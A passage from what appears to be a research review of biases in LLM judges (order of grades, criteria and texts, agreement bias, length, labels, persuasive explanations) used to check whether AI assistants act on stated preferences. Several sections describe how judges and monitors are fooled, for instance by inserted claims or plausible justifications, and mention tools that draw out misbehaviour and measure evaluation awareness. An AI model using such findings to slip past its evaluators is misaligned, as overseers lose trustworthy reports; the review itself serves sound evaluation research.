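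Yang and colleagues also let judges debate for up to three rounds. Pairing a weak judge with a strong one was much more accurate than using the weak judge alone. For example, Qwen3-4B reached 61.7% alone and 89.7% when paired with GLM-5.1. But GLM-5.1 alone reached 90.0%, so the debate did no better than using the stronger judge. Pairs of similar strength gained at most 5 percentage points. The software also replaced unreadable answers with default verdicts and didn't record how often, so the effect of the debate remains unclear.

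*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) gives a reason for more optimism about mixed panels. It examines four judges that changed some verdicts after edits that should have made no difference. For any two judges, both changed their verdicts on less than a fifth of the items where at least one did. If three judges change their verdicts independently, a majority vote changes less often than any one of them, and the proportional reduction is largest for judges that are already stable. If each judge changes 30% of its verdicts, the panel changes 22%, while if each changes 10%, the panel changes 3%.

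Low overlap does not prove that two judges are independent. Two independent judges that each change 30% of their verdicts would have an overlap of about 0.18, while two that each change 10% would have an overlap of about 0.05. An overlap just under 0.2 would therefore suggest independence if each judge changes 30% of its verdicts, but strong dependence if each changes 10%. Judges that change their verdicts on different items can also share errors on the items where their verdicts never change.

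Agreement between judges cannot reveal errors they share, such as the one Contreras's ratings of responsiveness suggested. Choosing judges for their agreement can make the problem worse. Cahyono picked both judges after each had matched a third model, GPT-6.1 Terra, on 91% of verdicts in a small trial. This method would also favour judges that miss the same things as that model.

Planted behaviour can expose errors that judges share, because the researcher knows the right verdict. The best three-judge panel that Dev and colleagues could form from their four judges still missed 2 of the 16 planted violations, as many as GPT-4o missed alone. If the panel decided by majority, at least two of its members must have missed each of those violations. If three judges each missed one violation in eight and erred independently, their majority would miss fewer than one of the 16 on average. Two misses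 are too few to prove that the judges tend to miss the same violations, but a larger planted set could settle the question without verdicts from human annotators.

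## Experiments on the order of options, criteria and texts

Planted behaviour tests whether a judge notices a change in the transcript. Researchers can also keep the transcript the same and change the order of the options, criteria and texts in the prompt. The correct verdict stays the same, so if the judge's verdict changes with the order, the judge is making errors. Researchers can find these errors without labelling the correct verdicts.

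A judge's prompt can contain three ordered lists: the grades on offer, the criteria to score in one call, and the two texts to compare. A judge that checks one transcript against one preference statement has only the list of grades, so only the order of the grades can affect its verdict. The order of criteria matters when a researcher puts several preference statements into one prompt to save money, and the order of texts matters in studies that ask which of two answers fits a preference better. The judge in Taubenfeld and colleagues' study reads a single answer but matches it to one of two prepared actions. Those actions are options, like grades, so their order can matter in the same way.

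### The order of the grades

In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) treat grading as a multiple-choice question. They tested six open-weight judges on 2,816 items from four datasets: two of chatbot answers (MT-Bench and Vicuna), one of news summaries (SummEval) and one of short stories (HANNA). Each judge read a text and a list of five scores, each with a description, then wrote feedback and returned one score.

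If the scores are always listed in the same order, nobody can tell whether a judge often returns a 5 because many texts deserve it or because 5 comes last. Xu and colleagues therefore had each judge read every text ten times, with the scores listed in ten different orders, so that each score appeared twice in each position. A judge that always gave a text the same score would choose each position in exactly 20% of readings.

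On the news summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the last option 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B chose the last 16.8% of the time and the first 27.8%, while GPT-OSS-120B chose each close to 20% of the time, an even share. Gemma must have departed from its usual grade for a text in at least 11% of readings, because only such readings can produce its excess of 11.4 percentage points for the last option.

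The chi-squared test measures whether such a deviation is larger than chance would produce:

χ² = sum over all places of (observed count − expected count)² / expected count

Gemma-3-27B read each of 1,600 summary items ten times, making 16,000 choices among five places. If position had no effect, the expected count for each place would be 3,200. The model chose the last place about 5,020 times and the first about 1,840 times. These two places contribute roughly 1,040 and 580 to a chi-squared statistic of 1,692. The statistic would exceed 9.49 by chance only 5% of the time. It exceeded that value in 19 of the 24 combinations of judge and dataset.

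The statistic grows with the number of readings, so a large experiment can make a trivial bias significant. GPT-OSS-120B scored 25.2 on the summaries, well above 9.49, although it chose the first place 20.3% of the time and the last 21.1%. Cramér's V corrects for this:

V = √(χ² / (N × (n − 1)))

N is the number of readings and n is the number of grades. V is 0 when the judge chooses all places equally often and 1 when it always chooses the same place. On the summaries, V is 0.16 for Gemma-3-27B and 0.02 for GPT-OSS-120B. Xu and colleagues also repeated the experiment with shorter and longer lists. The table gives V averaged over datasets.

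| Grades | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-OSS-120B | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.5-27B | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.035 | 0.049 | 0.098 | 0.096 | 0.168 | 0.172 |
| 3 | 0.035 | 0.025 | 0.064 | 0.060 | 0.059 | 0.066 |
| 5 | 0.080 | 0.019 | 0.040 | 0.042 | 0.069 | 0.114 |
| 9 | 0.036 | 0.022 | 0.071 | 0.065 | 0.158 | 0.220 |

With two grades, V is the difference between how often each position is chosen, so 0.172 corresponds to about 59% for one and 41% for the other. Five of the six judges were more biased with two grades than with five, probably because a middling text fits neither of two extreme descriptions, so position has more influence on the choice. Limiting the verdicts to "confirms" and "contradicts" could therefore make order matter more.

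Nine grades also look worse than five for every judge except GPT-OSS-20B, but the table exaggerates the difference because its nine-grade row covers only the summaries and stories. Gemma-3-27B was already most biased on those two datasets with five grades. Its V there rose from about 0.15 with five grades to 0.22 with nine, which is much less than a doubling.

Xu and colleagues describe the direction of the bias as a property of the model. That holds for most of their judges, but Gemma-3-12B favoured the last position on the summaries and the first on the Vicuna answers. A researcher should therefore measure the bias on the kind of transcript the study will use. All six judges are open-weight models, so the figures don't show how the strongest commercial judges behave. Huang's study of yes-no bias provides some reassuring evidence about those, since swapping the judge's options reversed no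 committed verdict.

### Rotating the verdict scale

Reversing a scale that runs from "strongly confirms" to "strongly contradicts" cannot show whether a judge favours the middle position, because "neutral" is in the middle both times. A judge with this bias would return too many neutral verdicts with either order. Rotating the list, by moving the top grade to the bottom one step at a time, can reveal the bias because it changes the position of "neutral".

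| Order | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Strongly confirms | Somewhat confirms | Neutral | Somewhat contradicts | Strongly contradicts |
| 2 | Somewhat confirms | Neutral | Somewhat contradicts | Strongly contradicts | Strongly confirms |
| 3 | Neutral | Somewhat contradicts | Strongly contradicts | Strongly confirms | Somewhat confirms |
| 4 | Somewhat contradicts | Strongly contradicts | Strongly confirms | Somewhat confirms | Neutral |
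| 5 | Strongly contradicts | Strongly confirms | Somewhat confirms | Neutral | Somewhat contradicts |

Reading each row from right to left gives the other five orders. Suppose a judge reads the grapefruit answer whose only hedge is "probably", and returns "neutral" in the two orders where "neutral" is last and "somewhat confirms" in the other eight. This could be a coincidence on one transcript, but if it happens on many, the judge favours whichever option is last.

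If the "no evidence" option always comes last, a judge with Gemma-3-27B's bias will choose it too often. The researcher can rotate it with the others, which makes six options and twelve orders, or ask in a separate call whether the transcript bears on the preference.

Labelling grades with letters or numbers can cause errors that look like position bias. *Your LLM Judge may be biased*, an early online post, describes a test in which Llama 2 classified film reviews as "(A) Negative" or "(B) Positive". It was right on all the positive reviews but only 15% of the negative ones. The model still favoured "(B)" when the researchers put it at the top of the list, so the bias was towards the letter rather than the last position. After they replaced the letters with P and N, it was right on 75% of the positive reviews and 96% of the negative ones.

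The numbering of a rubric has a similar effect. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, reversed rubric scales so that 1 instead of 5 meant "excellent", and checked how often judges kept their verdicts. They also ran the original rubric twice, because judges sometimes change their verdicts even when the rubric stays the same. On the news summaries, Gemma-4-31B gave the same verdict 97.7% of the time when the original rubric was repeated and 80.8% after the reversal, a drop of 17 percentage points. GPT-5.4's rate after the reversal was similar, at 81.9%, but this was only 4 points below its 86.2% with the original rubric. The drop exceeded 2 points in 30 of 35 combinations of judge and dataset.

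A test of the verdict scale needs the same baseline of a few repeated runs in one fixed order. Offering the grades as words, without numbers or letters, also seems safer. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) instead recommends listing scores in descending order or labelling them with letters or Roman numerals. Those remedies may suit the judges in that study, but no fixed order can suit both a judge that favours the first position and one that favours the last.

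### What reordering buys

Averaging over different orders spreads the bias evenly across the grades. Xu and colleagues tested whether it also brings verdicts closer to people's by comparing three sets of ten readings of each text: one in each of the ten balanced orders, one in each of ten random orders, and ten in the usual order. They ran all six judges on the two datasets with human ratings, which gives 12 combinations of judge and dataset.

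The balanced orders correlated better with human ratings than the fixed order in 8 of the 12 comparisons, by up to 0.083, and were never detectably worse. The gains were mainly among strongly biased judges, but a larger bias did not always bring a larger gain. Gemma-3-27B had by far the largest bias on the summaries but gained only 0.027 there, while Qwen3.5-27B had a much smaller bias on the stories and gained 0.076.

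These gains may understate the benefit for a study that counts confirmations, because correlation changes little when scores all shift in the same direction. If "strongly contradicts" is always the last option, a judge that favours the last option will make an assistant look less faithful to its stated preferences than it is, even if the judge ranks the transcripts well.

Ten readings of each transcript are rarely necessary. Reading it in three different orders gave about two-thirds of the improvement from ten, and five orders gave about 85%. Repeating the fixed order ten times at temperature zero gave only 8% of that improvement, because the judge mostly repeated its choice. Random orders did about as well as balanced ones. Three random orders are reasonable for a large study, while the full set of ten is better for measuring the bias on a small sample.

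Changing the prompt's wording helped much less. Xu and colleagues estimated how much an option's position affected the judge's chance of choosing it, after allowing for the text and the judge's general tendency to choose each score. Telling the judge to ignore the order reduced the spread of these effects by 1%, and asking it to check the options step by step reduced it by 8%. Writing the options as prose instead of a list increased the spread by 21%. The best prompt included two worked examples, one for each end of the scale, and reduced the spread by 34%. In a preference study, these could be one transcript that strongly confirms the stated preference and one that strongly contradicts it. Changing the temperature made no difference to the bias, and more reasoning did not reliably reduce it.

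Order can also change which answer ranks first. In three of the datasets, each prompt had answers from four models. Xu and colleagues ranked the four answers by their scores under the fixed order, then by their average scores over the balanced orders. The top-ranked answer differed on 15% to 41% of prompts, depending on the judge and dataset. Even for GPT-OSS-120B, the least biased judge, it differed on 21% to 38% of prompts.

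These figures probably overstate the effect of order. Under a fixed order at temperature zero, a judge gives mostly whole-number scores, so two answers will often tie for first place. Averaging over ten orders breaks most of those ties, and the paper does not explain how it handled them, so some of the changes may be ties that the extra readings resolved. The risk is greatest when a researcher uses scores to pick single transcripts, such as the clearest contradiction of a stated preference. Comparing two assistants over hundreds of transcripts is safer, as long as the judge's bias affects both in the same way.

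### Several criteria in one prompt

A researcher who wants to check an assistant against ten preference statements can get all ten verdicts in one call. This costs much less than making ten calls, but the position of each statement can then influence its verdict.

In a second experiment, Xu and colleagues had the judges score all the criteria of a text at once, six for the stories and four for the summaries. They rotated the order of the criteria but not of the scores. For each judge and criterion, they used a Friedman test, which ranks the scores each text received with the criterion in different positions and checks whether some positions tend to rank higher across texts. The test detected an effect of position in 58 of 60 cases.

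The effects were large for a five-point scale. A criterion's average score differed by 0.21 to 0.53 points between its best and worst positions, depending on the judge and dataset, and by as much as 0.80 for one criterion. Qwen3.5-9B rated the stories' engagement 0.52 points above its own average when that criterion came first, and 0.25 below when it came fourth. GPT-OSS-120B was hardly affected by the order of the scores, but its ratings moved by 0.25 to 0.30 points on average with the order of the criteria. A judge that passes the rotation test for grades can therefore still be affected by the order of the criteria.

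Under these prompts, the judge had to return only scores. A judge that first quotes evidence for each statement may be less sensitive to order, but the experiment didn't test that. Rotating the order of the criteria and averaging the scores improved the correlation with human ratings in 6 of 12 combinations.

The alternative is to ask about one criterion at a time. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) does this in its main runs to avoid halo effects, in which a rater's impression of one quality affects the ratings of others. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) compared both approaches against human labels. It used Petri, a tool in which one model invents situations to draw misbehaviour out of another. Petri's judge normally scores about forty dimensions of a transcript in one call. The researchers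 built a version that scores one dimension per call, with the same description of that dimension.

Ahlqvist and colleagues compared a judge that scores all dimensions together with one that scores a single dimension at a time. They tested both on evaluation awareness, meaning how clearly the tested model says it is being tested. One of the researchers rated 65 transcripts from 1 to 10. With Claude Opus 5 as the judge, scoring one dimension at a time raised the rank correlation with these ratings from 0.763 to 0.815. It also reduced how far the judge's scores fell below the researcher's, from an average of 1.02 points to 0.15. The team then adopted the one-dimension judge for evaluation awareness and for checking whether a test stayed on its intended subject.

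The gain in correlation is small for a sample of 65 transcripts. It is more persuasive that the shortfall nearly disappeared, because a judge that scores a full point too low would miss cases near a cut-off. However, the human ratings were not fully independent, because the rater read the judges' scores and justifications while rating, though without knowing which judge had written them. At least one judge had also already flagged every transcript, so the comparison provides little evidence about behaviour that all the judges missed.

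The choice of model mattered far more than the number of dimensions. GPT-5.4 improved only from 0.162 to 0.247. The experiment varied how many dimensions shared a call, not their order, so it complements Xu and colleagues' result but doesn't confirm it. Together, the two results support judging one preference statement per call. Much of the extra cost can be avoided by placing the transcript at the start of every prompt, as Ahlqvist and colleagues did, so that the provider's system can store it and reuse it for the next dimension.

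Separate calls are not always better. Ahlqvist and colleagues kept the forty-dimension judge for the overall score of how concerning a transcript is, because that score draws on the others. A researcher who wants one verdict on whether an assistant lives up to its stated preferences overall would have a similar reason to judge them all in a single call.

### Two texts in one prompt

Most early work on order concerned pairs of texts. "Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena", which introduced MT-Bench in 2023, already had judges compare each pair in both orders to cancel the effect of order. Norman and colleagues cite studies from 2024 and 2025 in which swapping the texts changed 25% to 50% of verdicts. In their own tests in spring 2026, the median judge changed 9% of its verdicts on MT-Bench and 17% on the harder JudgeBench.

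Some current judges are much less consistent on other material. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), which compares chatbot answers that contain advertising, eight judges gave inconsistent verdicts an average of 31.4% of the time when the answers were swapped. The most stable judge did so 24.4% of the time. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 gave contradictory verdicts on 55.6% of the pairs in one dataset.

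A judge's position bias can also vary from task to task. Claude Haiku 4.5 had only a small position bias in Norman and colleagues' tests. But *BayesJudge* (2026) identifies 908 pairs of news summaries for which order affected Haiku's verdict. Haiku chose whichever summary came second for 794 of those pairs, and whichever came first for only one.

How close the two texts are in quality may explain such differences. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) links judges' inconsistency to this gap and argues that the pairs that contribute most to measured inconsistency often matter least for ranking. That reasoning suits studies that rank models, but when a study reports how often an assistant's answers fit a preference, close cases count as much as clear ones.

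Researchers often discard pairs whose verdict changes with the order, which can exaggerate a result. In *The Missing Coefficients*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) customised models to simulated users' tastes and had judges compare their output with a generic model's. On summaries of chest X-ray reports, 34.9% of the verdicts changed with the order. The customised models won 88.4% of comparisons when ties and order-dependent verdicts were excluded, but 74.0% when each of these counted as half a win. Dropping transcripts whose grade changes when the verdict scale is rotated would have a similar effect, because it removes the borderline cases.

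Shen and colleagues' study is especially relevant to preference judging because each judge worked from a written description of what a user wants. One description, called Ward, describes a hospital doctor who prefers the summary that leaves out less of what matters for treatment. Another describes an emergency doctor who wants the urgent conclusion stated first and briefly. In the original test, the judge with the Ward description preferred summaries from the model customised for Ward over those from the model customised for the emergency doctor.

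The researchers then paraphrased the descriptions and left the summaries unchanged. With the new Ward description, the share of verdicts that depended on order rose from 49.4% to 73.4%. Only 119 comparisons still had a clear winner, and the Ward model won 34.5% of them, so the judge's preference had reversed. Repeating the test with the original descriptions would not have revealed this sensitivity to wording, since the summary judges gave consistent verdicts when the researchers ran them again about thirteen hours later (kappa between the two runs was at least 0.90 for every description).

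This was the worst of six such comparisons. In the other five, the preferences kept their direction after the paraphrase. The result is also weak evidence about vagueness, because the original Ward description was a full paragraph that named the findings to look for and ranked omissions as worse than extra length, and nothing indicates that the paraphrase was vaguer. It does show that a detailed description does not guarantee stable verdicts, and that rewording alone can leave most of them dependent on order.

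A vague preference statement could plausibly have the same effect. If an assistant leaves out a trivial doubt, the statement about uncertainty makes both "somewhat contradicts" and "neutral" defensible, and the judge may choose between them by their position in the list. A researcher can test this by writing a more precise version, such as "I prefer to tell users about any doubt that could change what they do", and several paraphrases of both versions. The judge then grades the same transcripts with each wording and with the grades in rotated orders. If verdicts change less with the precise version, the vague statement was part of the problem. If they change as much with both, the judge or the transcripts are the more likely cause.

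## Experiments on other biases and on the design of the scale

Reordering the grades, rewording the task, or adding length or an explanation from the assistant can change a judge's verdict on the same behaviour. Current judges still have such biases. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) ran twelve bias tests, including one for position, on judges that compare two answers. The median judge from 2026 changed 9.7 of every 100 verdicts beyond what chance would produce, compared with 8.7 for GPT-4o and 14.0 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. For a study that counts confirmations, the direction of a bias matters as much as its size, because errors in one direction add up instead of partly cancelling.

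### Agreement bias

Agreement bias is a tendency to find that behaviour meets the description in the prompt. *Let's Think in Two Steps* (Andrade, Cha and colleagues, 2025) measured it in models that check the work of agents operating a web browser or desktop computer. For about 1,300 runs, a judge read the task, the agent's actions and the screenshots, and answered "success", "partial success" or "failure". Programs determined the correct answers by inspecting the final state of the computer, and partial success counted as failure. The table gives results for four of the judges, first with an ordinary prompt and then with the two-step remedy described below.

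| Judge | Successes recognised | Failures caught | Youden's J | Successes, two steps | Failures, two steps | Youden's J, two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 96% | 40% | 0.36 | 92% | 65% | 0.57 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 55% | 0.49 | 88% | 76% | 0.64 |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | 64% | 0.54 | 87% | 78% | 0.65 |
| GPT-5 | 86% | 78% | 0.64 | 85% | 87% | 0.72 |

With the ordinary prompt, GPT-4.1 Mini missed 4% of the successes and 60% of the failures. A preference judge with the same bias would return too many confirmations, especially for an assistant that rarely acts on its stated preference.

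Stronger judges are less biased, but judges miss more failures when the agent is stronger. On web tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 63% of failures when the agent ran on the older Gemini 2.0 Flash, and 47% when the agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash itself. Gemini 2.0 Flash caught only 28% of the newer agent's failures. A researcher who keeps an old judge while testing newer assistants could therefore see the share of confirmations rise even if the assistants' behaviour did not match their stated preferences more often. Neither majority voting nor using a judge from another model family removed the bias.

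Andrade and colleagues also rewrote the scoring instructions in 28 ways, using named grades, numbers, true-or-false statements and shuffled criteria. Under almost all of these versions, the verdicts clustered at the favourable end. On average, judges called about 70% of the runs successes, but only 57% were. They chose "uncertain" in only 1–2% of cases. On one scale from 1 to 10, 74% of the scores fell in the top tenth of the range, and no cut-off can separate runs with the same score.

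When judges could only answer "success" or "failure", they caught 36% of the failures on web tasks. Adding "partial success" raised this to 47% and left the share of recognised successes at 90%. On desktop tasks the share of failures caught rose only from 61% to 63%, and scales with more than three grades did no better than three. A flawed run that moves from "success" to "partial success" counts as a caught failure only if the researcher treats partial success as failure. On the verdict scale, judges would probably give the same doubtful cases "somewhat confirms", so a researcher who accepts any confirming grade would lose the benefit.

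### Stating first what confirmation would look like

The two-step remedy has the judge describe how people usually do a task before it sees what the agent did. The judge first writes this description from the task and the opening screenshot. It then receives the description together with the full record and gives its verdict. In one case, an agent that had to buy the cheapest product of a certain kind searched for the product and put the first result in the cart. Ordinary judges accepted this, but the two-step judge detected that the agent had never compared prices.

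The remedy improved the balance of verdicts for every judge, though most recognised slightly fewer successes. Some of these missed successes are disputable. For example, if an agent buys the first result and it happens to be the cheapest, the checking program accepts the purchase, but the two-step judge may reject it because the agent found the cheapest option by luck. Andrade and colleagues found that the ordinary judging prompt works about as well for the first step as a special one, provided the two steps stay separate.

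For the census transcript, the first prompt would contain the statement about uncertainty, the user's question and the log up to the point where the assistant has found the two conflicting figures. The judge would predict what an assistant with this preference would do next, and describe what would count as the opposite. It might predict that the assistant would give both figures or mention that the sources disagree. It would read the reply, "4,400", only after making this prediction. The researcher has to choose the stopping point carefully, because the user's question alone doesn't show that the sources conflict. Andrade and colleagues used only the opening of each run and left later stopping points to future work.

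The description can also be too narrow. If it requires the grapefruit answer to recommend a pharmacist, the judge may give a lower score to an assistant that admits its doubt and recommends nothing. Asking for several acceptable ways to act on the preference should reduce this risk. In Taubenfeld and colleagues' study, the two prepared actions took the place of the first step.

### Reversing the preference statement

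When a judge checks whether an agent succeeded, a bias towards agreeing with the description and a bias towards being generous to the agent lead to the same verdict. Grading against preference statements can separate the two. For example, a consistent judge should answer that the census transcript "strongly contradicts" the statement "I prefer to tell users about uncertainty" and, in a second grading, that it "strongly confirms" the statement "I prefer to keep my doubts from users".

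Number the grades from −2 for "strongly contradicts" to +2 for "strongly confirms". Let s be the grade the transcript deserves under the original statement, a the judge's agreement bias, and g its generosity, meaning a tendency to see good conduct in the assistant. If disclosure is the good conduct, then:

grade under the original statement = s + a + g

grade under the reversed statement = −s + a − g

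Half the sum of the two grades is the agreement bias, a, and half their difference is s + g. Grading against both statements therefore measures and removes agreement bias, but leaves the generosity, g, in the result. A judge that returns "somewhat confirms" both times has an agreement bias of one grade, and its verdicts support neither statement. The arithmetic works better for averages over many transcripts than for a single one, because bias can't push a grade past the end of the scale.

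The second statement has to be the opposite of the first. "I have no preference about mentioning uncertainty" does not qualify, because an assistant without the preference might still mention its doubts. Adding "not" to the original statement risks the misreading of negation that Han and Kim found, so it is safer to word the opposite without a negation.

*Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) tests a related kind of suggestion. Its judges are agents that inspect another agent's record, and the experimenters inserted claims about what the record contained. Claiming that some category was present moved verdicts far more than asking the judges to check for it. On four of five datasets, claims that the agent had failed overturned more correct verdicts than claims that it had succeeded. The judges accepted unfavourable claims too, so they were evidently not just lenient. A reversed preference statement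 could therefore plausibly bias verdicts in its favour as well. But a claim about the outcome is a stronger hint than a statement of preference, so the experiment does not show how often verdicts would fail to reverse when the preference is reversed.

The research supports some choices in the judge's prompt. "Check whether the transcript confirms or contradicts this statement" is safer than "This assistant tells users about uncertainty. Find the evidence." Researchers should also leave earlier assessments out of what the judge reads. Inserted claims had the largest effect when they seemed to come from a domain expert, but claims attributed to an earlier LLM judge also changed verdicts substantially. Inserted claims had about half as much effect in the middle of the record as in the system prompt or the last message.

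### The assistant's own explanation

Many transcripts contain the assistant's own justification. In the census log, it might write, "The 4,400 figure comes from a later edition, so the other one can be ignored." Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, measured how such text affects verdicts. Fourteen judges saw an image, a question and an answer, and graded the answer as definitely incorrect, probably incorrect, probably correct or definitely correct. They then graded the same answers with a supporting explanation added.

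Without explanations, the judges rejected 42.4% of the wrong answers. They rejected 29.7% when the answers came with a plain justification, and 28.6% when they came with the reasoning that had originally accompanied them. When a plausible explanation was added to wrong answers that the judges had called "definitely incorrect", they accepted 36–39% of them and called 23% "definitely correct". With empty filler instead of an explanation, those figures were only 10% and 7%, so the content of the explanation mattered more than its presence. Deliberate persuasion techniques worked no better on average than plain justifications.

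Judges also rejected fewer correct answers, 12.6% with plain justifications compared with 23.3% without. Youden's J barely changed, falling from 0.19 to 0.17. In the threshold model, explanations lower the threshold for acceptance but leave the judges' ability to tell right answers from wrong ones about the same. This shift barely shows in overall accuracy, which fell by less than two percentage points, but it is clear in the acceptance rate. In a set split evenly between right and wrong answers, these judges would accept 67% without explanations and 79% with them.

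The judges answered only 52% of the image questions correctly themselves, so they often had little basis for rejecting the explanation. However, persuasive explanations also misled them on easy questions. Two recent judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when they saw explanations, although Luna was misled on a second dataset.

Warning the judge and having it solve the question first both gave limited protection, which varied by model. Solving the question first resembles the two-step remedy that worked for Andrade and colleagues. Their remedy may have worked better because their judges already knew how to shop online, whereas a judge that cannot read a chart gains little from trying the question first.

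In a preference study, the bias would turn contradictions into confirmations whenever an assistant gives a good reason for ignoring its preference. To test for this, the judge can grade a sample twice, once with the full log and once with the actions and search results but without the justifications. People can then read the transcripts whose verdicts changed and decide which version misled the judge. This is better than deleting all the assistant's reasoning, which may be the only evidence that it noticed the conflict between the sources.

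### Labels that change the verdict and the reason

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, studied cues that carry no evidence. Judges compared two summaries of a document, one by a language model and one by an older program that extracts sentences. The summaries stayed the same across conditions, but judges saw either no labels, the true labels, swapped labels, a meaningless official-looking badge, or swapped labels followed by the true ones.

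Labels and badges shifted both the verdicts and the explanations. To isolate the effect on explanations, Tapwal and colleagues compared them only where the verdict was the same with swapped labels as with no labels, so a change could not come from defending a different verdict. This effect makes auditing a judge's reasons less reliable, since a reason can seem to be based on the text and still depend on the label. A preference judge that knows which company made the assistant might look for signs of that company's reputation, whether good or bad.

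Their remedy is to make the judge commit to its evidence before it expresses a preference. The judge first writes short notes on each criterion, with quotations from the source. It cannot edit these notes afterwards, and it must base its scores and final ranking on them alone. Labels affected verdicts and explanations much less with this method than with an ordinary prompt. But if the judge can see a label while it takes notes, the label could still affect which passages it quotes. Removing names and labels from the transcript takes little effort and is the better first step.

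### Length, formatting and own-family preference

The direction of length bias varies between judges. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, paired 50 answers with versions nearly three times as long that added elaboration but no new facts. An unbiased judge should call each pair a tie. The table shows the share of verdicts for the longer version minus the share for the shorter one. It also shows the share for answers with headings and bullet points minus the share for plain prose.

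| Judge | Preference for the longer answer | Preference for formatting |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

Claude chose the shorter answer in six more pairs than it chose the longer one, which could be chance, but the difference between Claude and Llama is too large to be chance. All five judges usually preferred the longer answer when it was more complete. Two people chose the formatted version 57% of the time in a sample of 30 pairs, while four of the judges chose it 73–97% of the time.

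These judges compared two answers, and grading one text may work differently. Maia Polo and colleagues found a bias against longer answers, so a researcher cannot assume that judges favour length. A judge that favours length could grade a page of general caveats as "strongly confirms" and a single precise doubt as "somewhat confirms", while a judge biased against length could do the reverse. To find the direction of a judge's bias, a researcher can add a paragraph of filler to some transcripts and have the judge grade both versions.

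Soumik compared several remedies for bias in judges. Making the judge reason step by step reduced the preference for formatting from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude. No remedy reduced length bias in all the judges. A prompt that combined a rubric, step-by-step reasoning and showing the answers in both orders raised Claude's agreement with people from 58.0% to 69.5% on ordinary chatbot answers. On LLMBar, a test set whose worse answers are superficially appealing, the same prompt lowered Llama's agreement from 66.5% to 53.5%. Researchers therefore need to test a remedy on the judge and the kind of text they will use. Formatting is easier to deal with, because they can remove it before the judge reads the transcript.

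The evidence on own-family preference is less clear. Soumik tested judges on 50 pairs of answers from Gemini and Claude and found that they did not consistently favour their own family. The answers also differed in content, so a judge that prefers an answer from its own family may be right to do so. Human labels can separate quality from favouritism. Suppose people find confirmations in 70% of the transcripts from each of two assistants, while the judge finds them in 80% for the assistant from its own family and 72% for the other. The judge is too lenient with both, but by eight points more with the assistant from its own family. Contreras used judges from other companies, which avoids this bias but does not measure it.

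### The judge's own opinions

A judge may also have a view on the question the assistant was answering. Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025), in *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, collected questions that divide people, such as moral dilemmas, matters of taste and political disputes. Five models first answered the questions and could say that a question was debatable. Each model then judged arguments for the two sides, written by another copy of itself. It could call a tie when it compared the two arguments directly. When it scored them separately out of 10, it counted as neutral if both got the same score.

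The models took sides far more often as judges. On matters of taste, GPT-4o was neutral 75 percentage points less often when it compared the arguments and 78 points less often when it scored them separately. When judges read one argument at a time, however, Claude 3.5 Haiku became more neutral on questions about causes, social norms and the interpretation of sentences, and most of the other models became more neutral on sentence interpretation.

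Not all of the drop reflects opinion, because giving two arguments exactly the same score is a stricter test than calling a question debatable, and Radharapu and colleagues noticed that judges paid attention to how well each side argued. Their debates, in which two models argued and a third judged, provide stronger evidence of a stable tendency. Claude 3.5 Haiku called a tie in 8–11% of debates and Llama 3.1 8B in 62–65%, whichever models were debating. In the threshold model, this means that the judges' neutral bands differ in width.

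If the scale's neutral band is narrow, the judge would score balanced transcripts as weak confirmations or contradictions, and its own view could decide which. For the statement "I prefer to stay neutral on political questions", a judge might read a one-sided answer as balanced because the judge agrees with the answer. A researcher can check for this by asking the judge the political question separately, then comparing its verdicts on equally one-sided answers for and against its position. Offering "neutral" explicitly also matters, because GPT-4o rarely took a neutral position when the prompt did not mention one.

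### Crowding at the top and in the middle

Agreement bias pushes grades towards the top of the scale, but in other tasks judges avoid both ends. Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, had models score clock drawings from a test for cognitive impairment on a scale from 0 (not recognisable as a clock) to 5 (accurate). The 597 drawings included about 100 for each score.

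GPT-5 was within one point of the human score on 92% of the drawings, about as good as the best model trained for the task. But it gave a 1 to 57 of the 97 drawings with a human score of 0, and a 4 to 60 of the 100 with a human score of 5. Some of this is unavoidable, because errors at the ends of a scale can only go inwards, but GPT-5 erred towards the middle on 34.0% of the drawings, compared with 25.6% for the trained model.

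GPT-5 seems to have different problems at the two ends of the scale. It gave a 0 to about 35% of the drawings that deserved a 0 and to only 2% of those that deserved a 1, so its zeros are strong evidence that a drawing deserves a 0, but it gives too few of them. At the top, it gave a 5 to 22% of the drawings that deserved a 5 and to 26% of those that deserved a 4. Zhang and colleagues take this as proof that GPT-5 can use the top score but avoids it. The results also show that its fives do not distinguish the best drawings from the second best, and adjusting the boundary cannot fix that.

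Thirty scored examples, five per grade, raised accuracy on the best drawings from 22% to 52%, but accuracy on the worst rose only from 35% to 41%. Zhang and colleagues also removed the medical terms from the prompt, in case those terms made the model cautious, and accuracy on the best drawings fell to 5%.

On the verdict scale, this bias would change "strongly" to "somewhat" without changing whether the verdict confirms or contradicts the preference. It would lower the count for a researcher who accepts only "strongly confirms", but hardly affect the count for one who accepts any confirming grade. Agreement bias is more serious for most studies because it can move verdicts across the neutral point.

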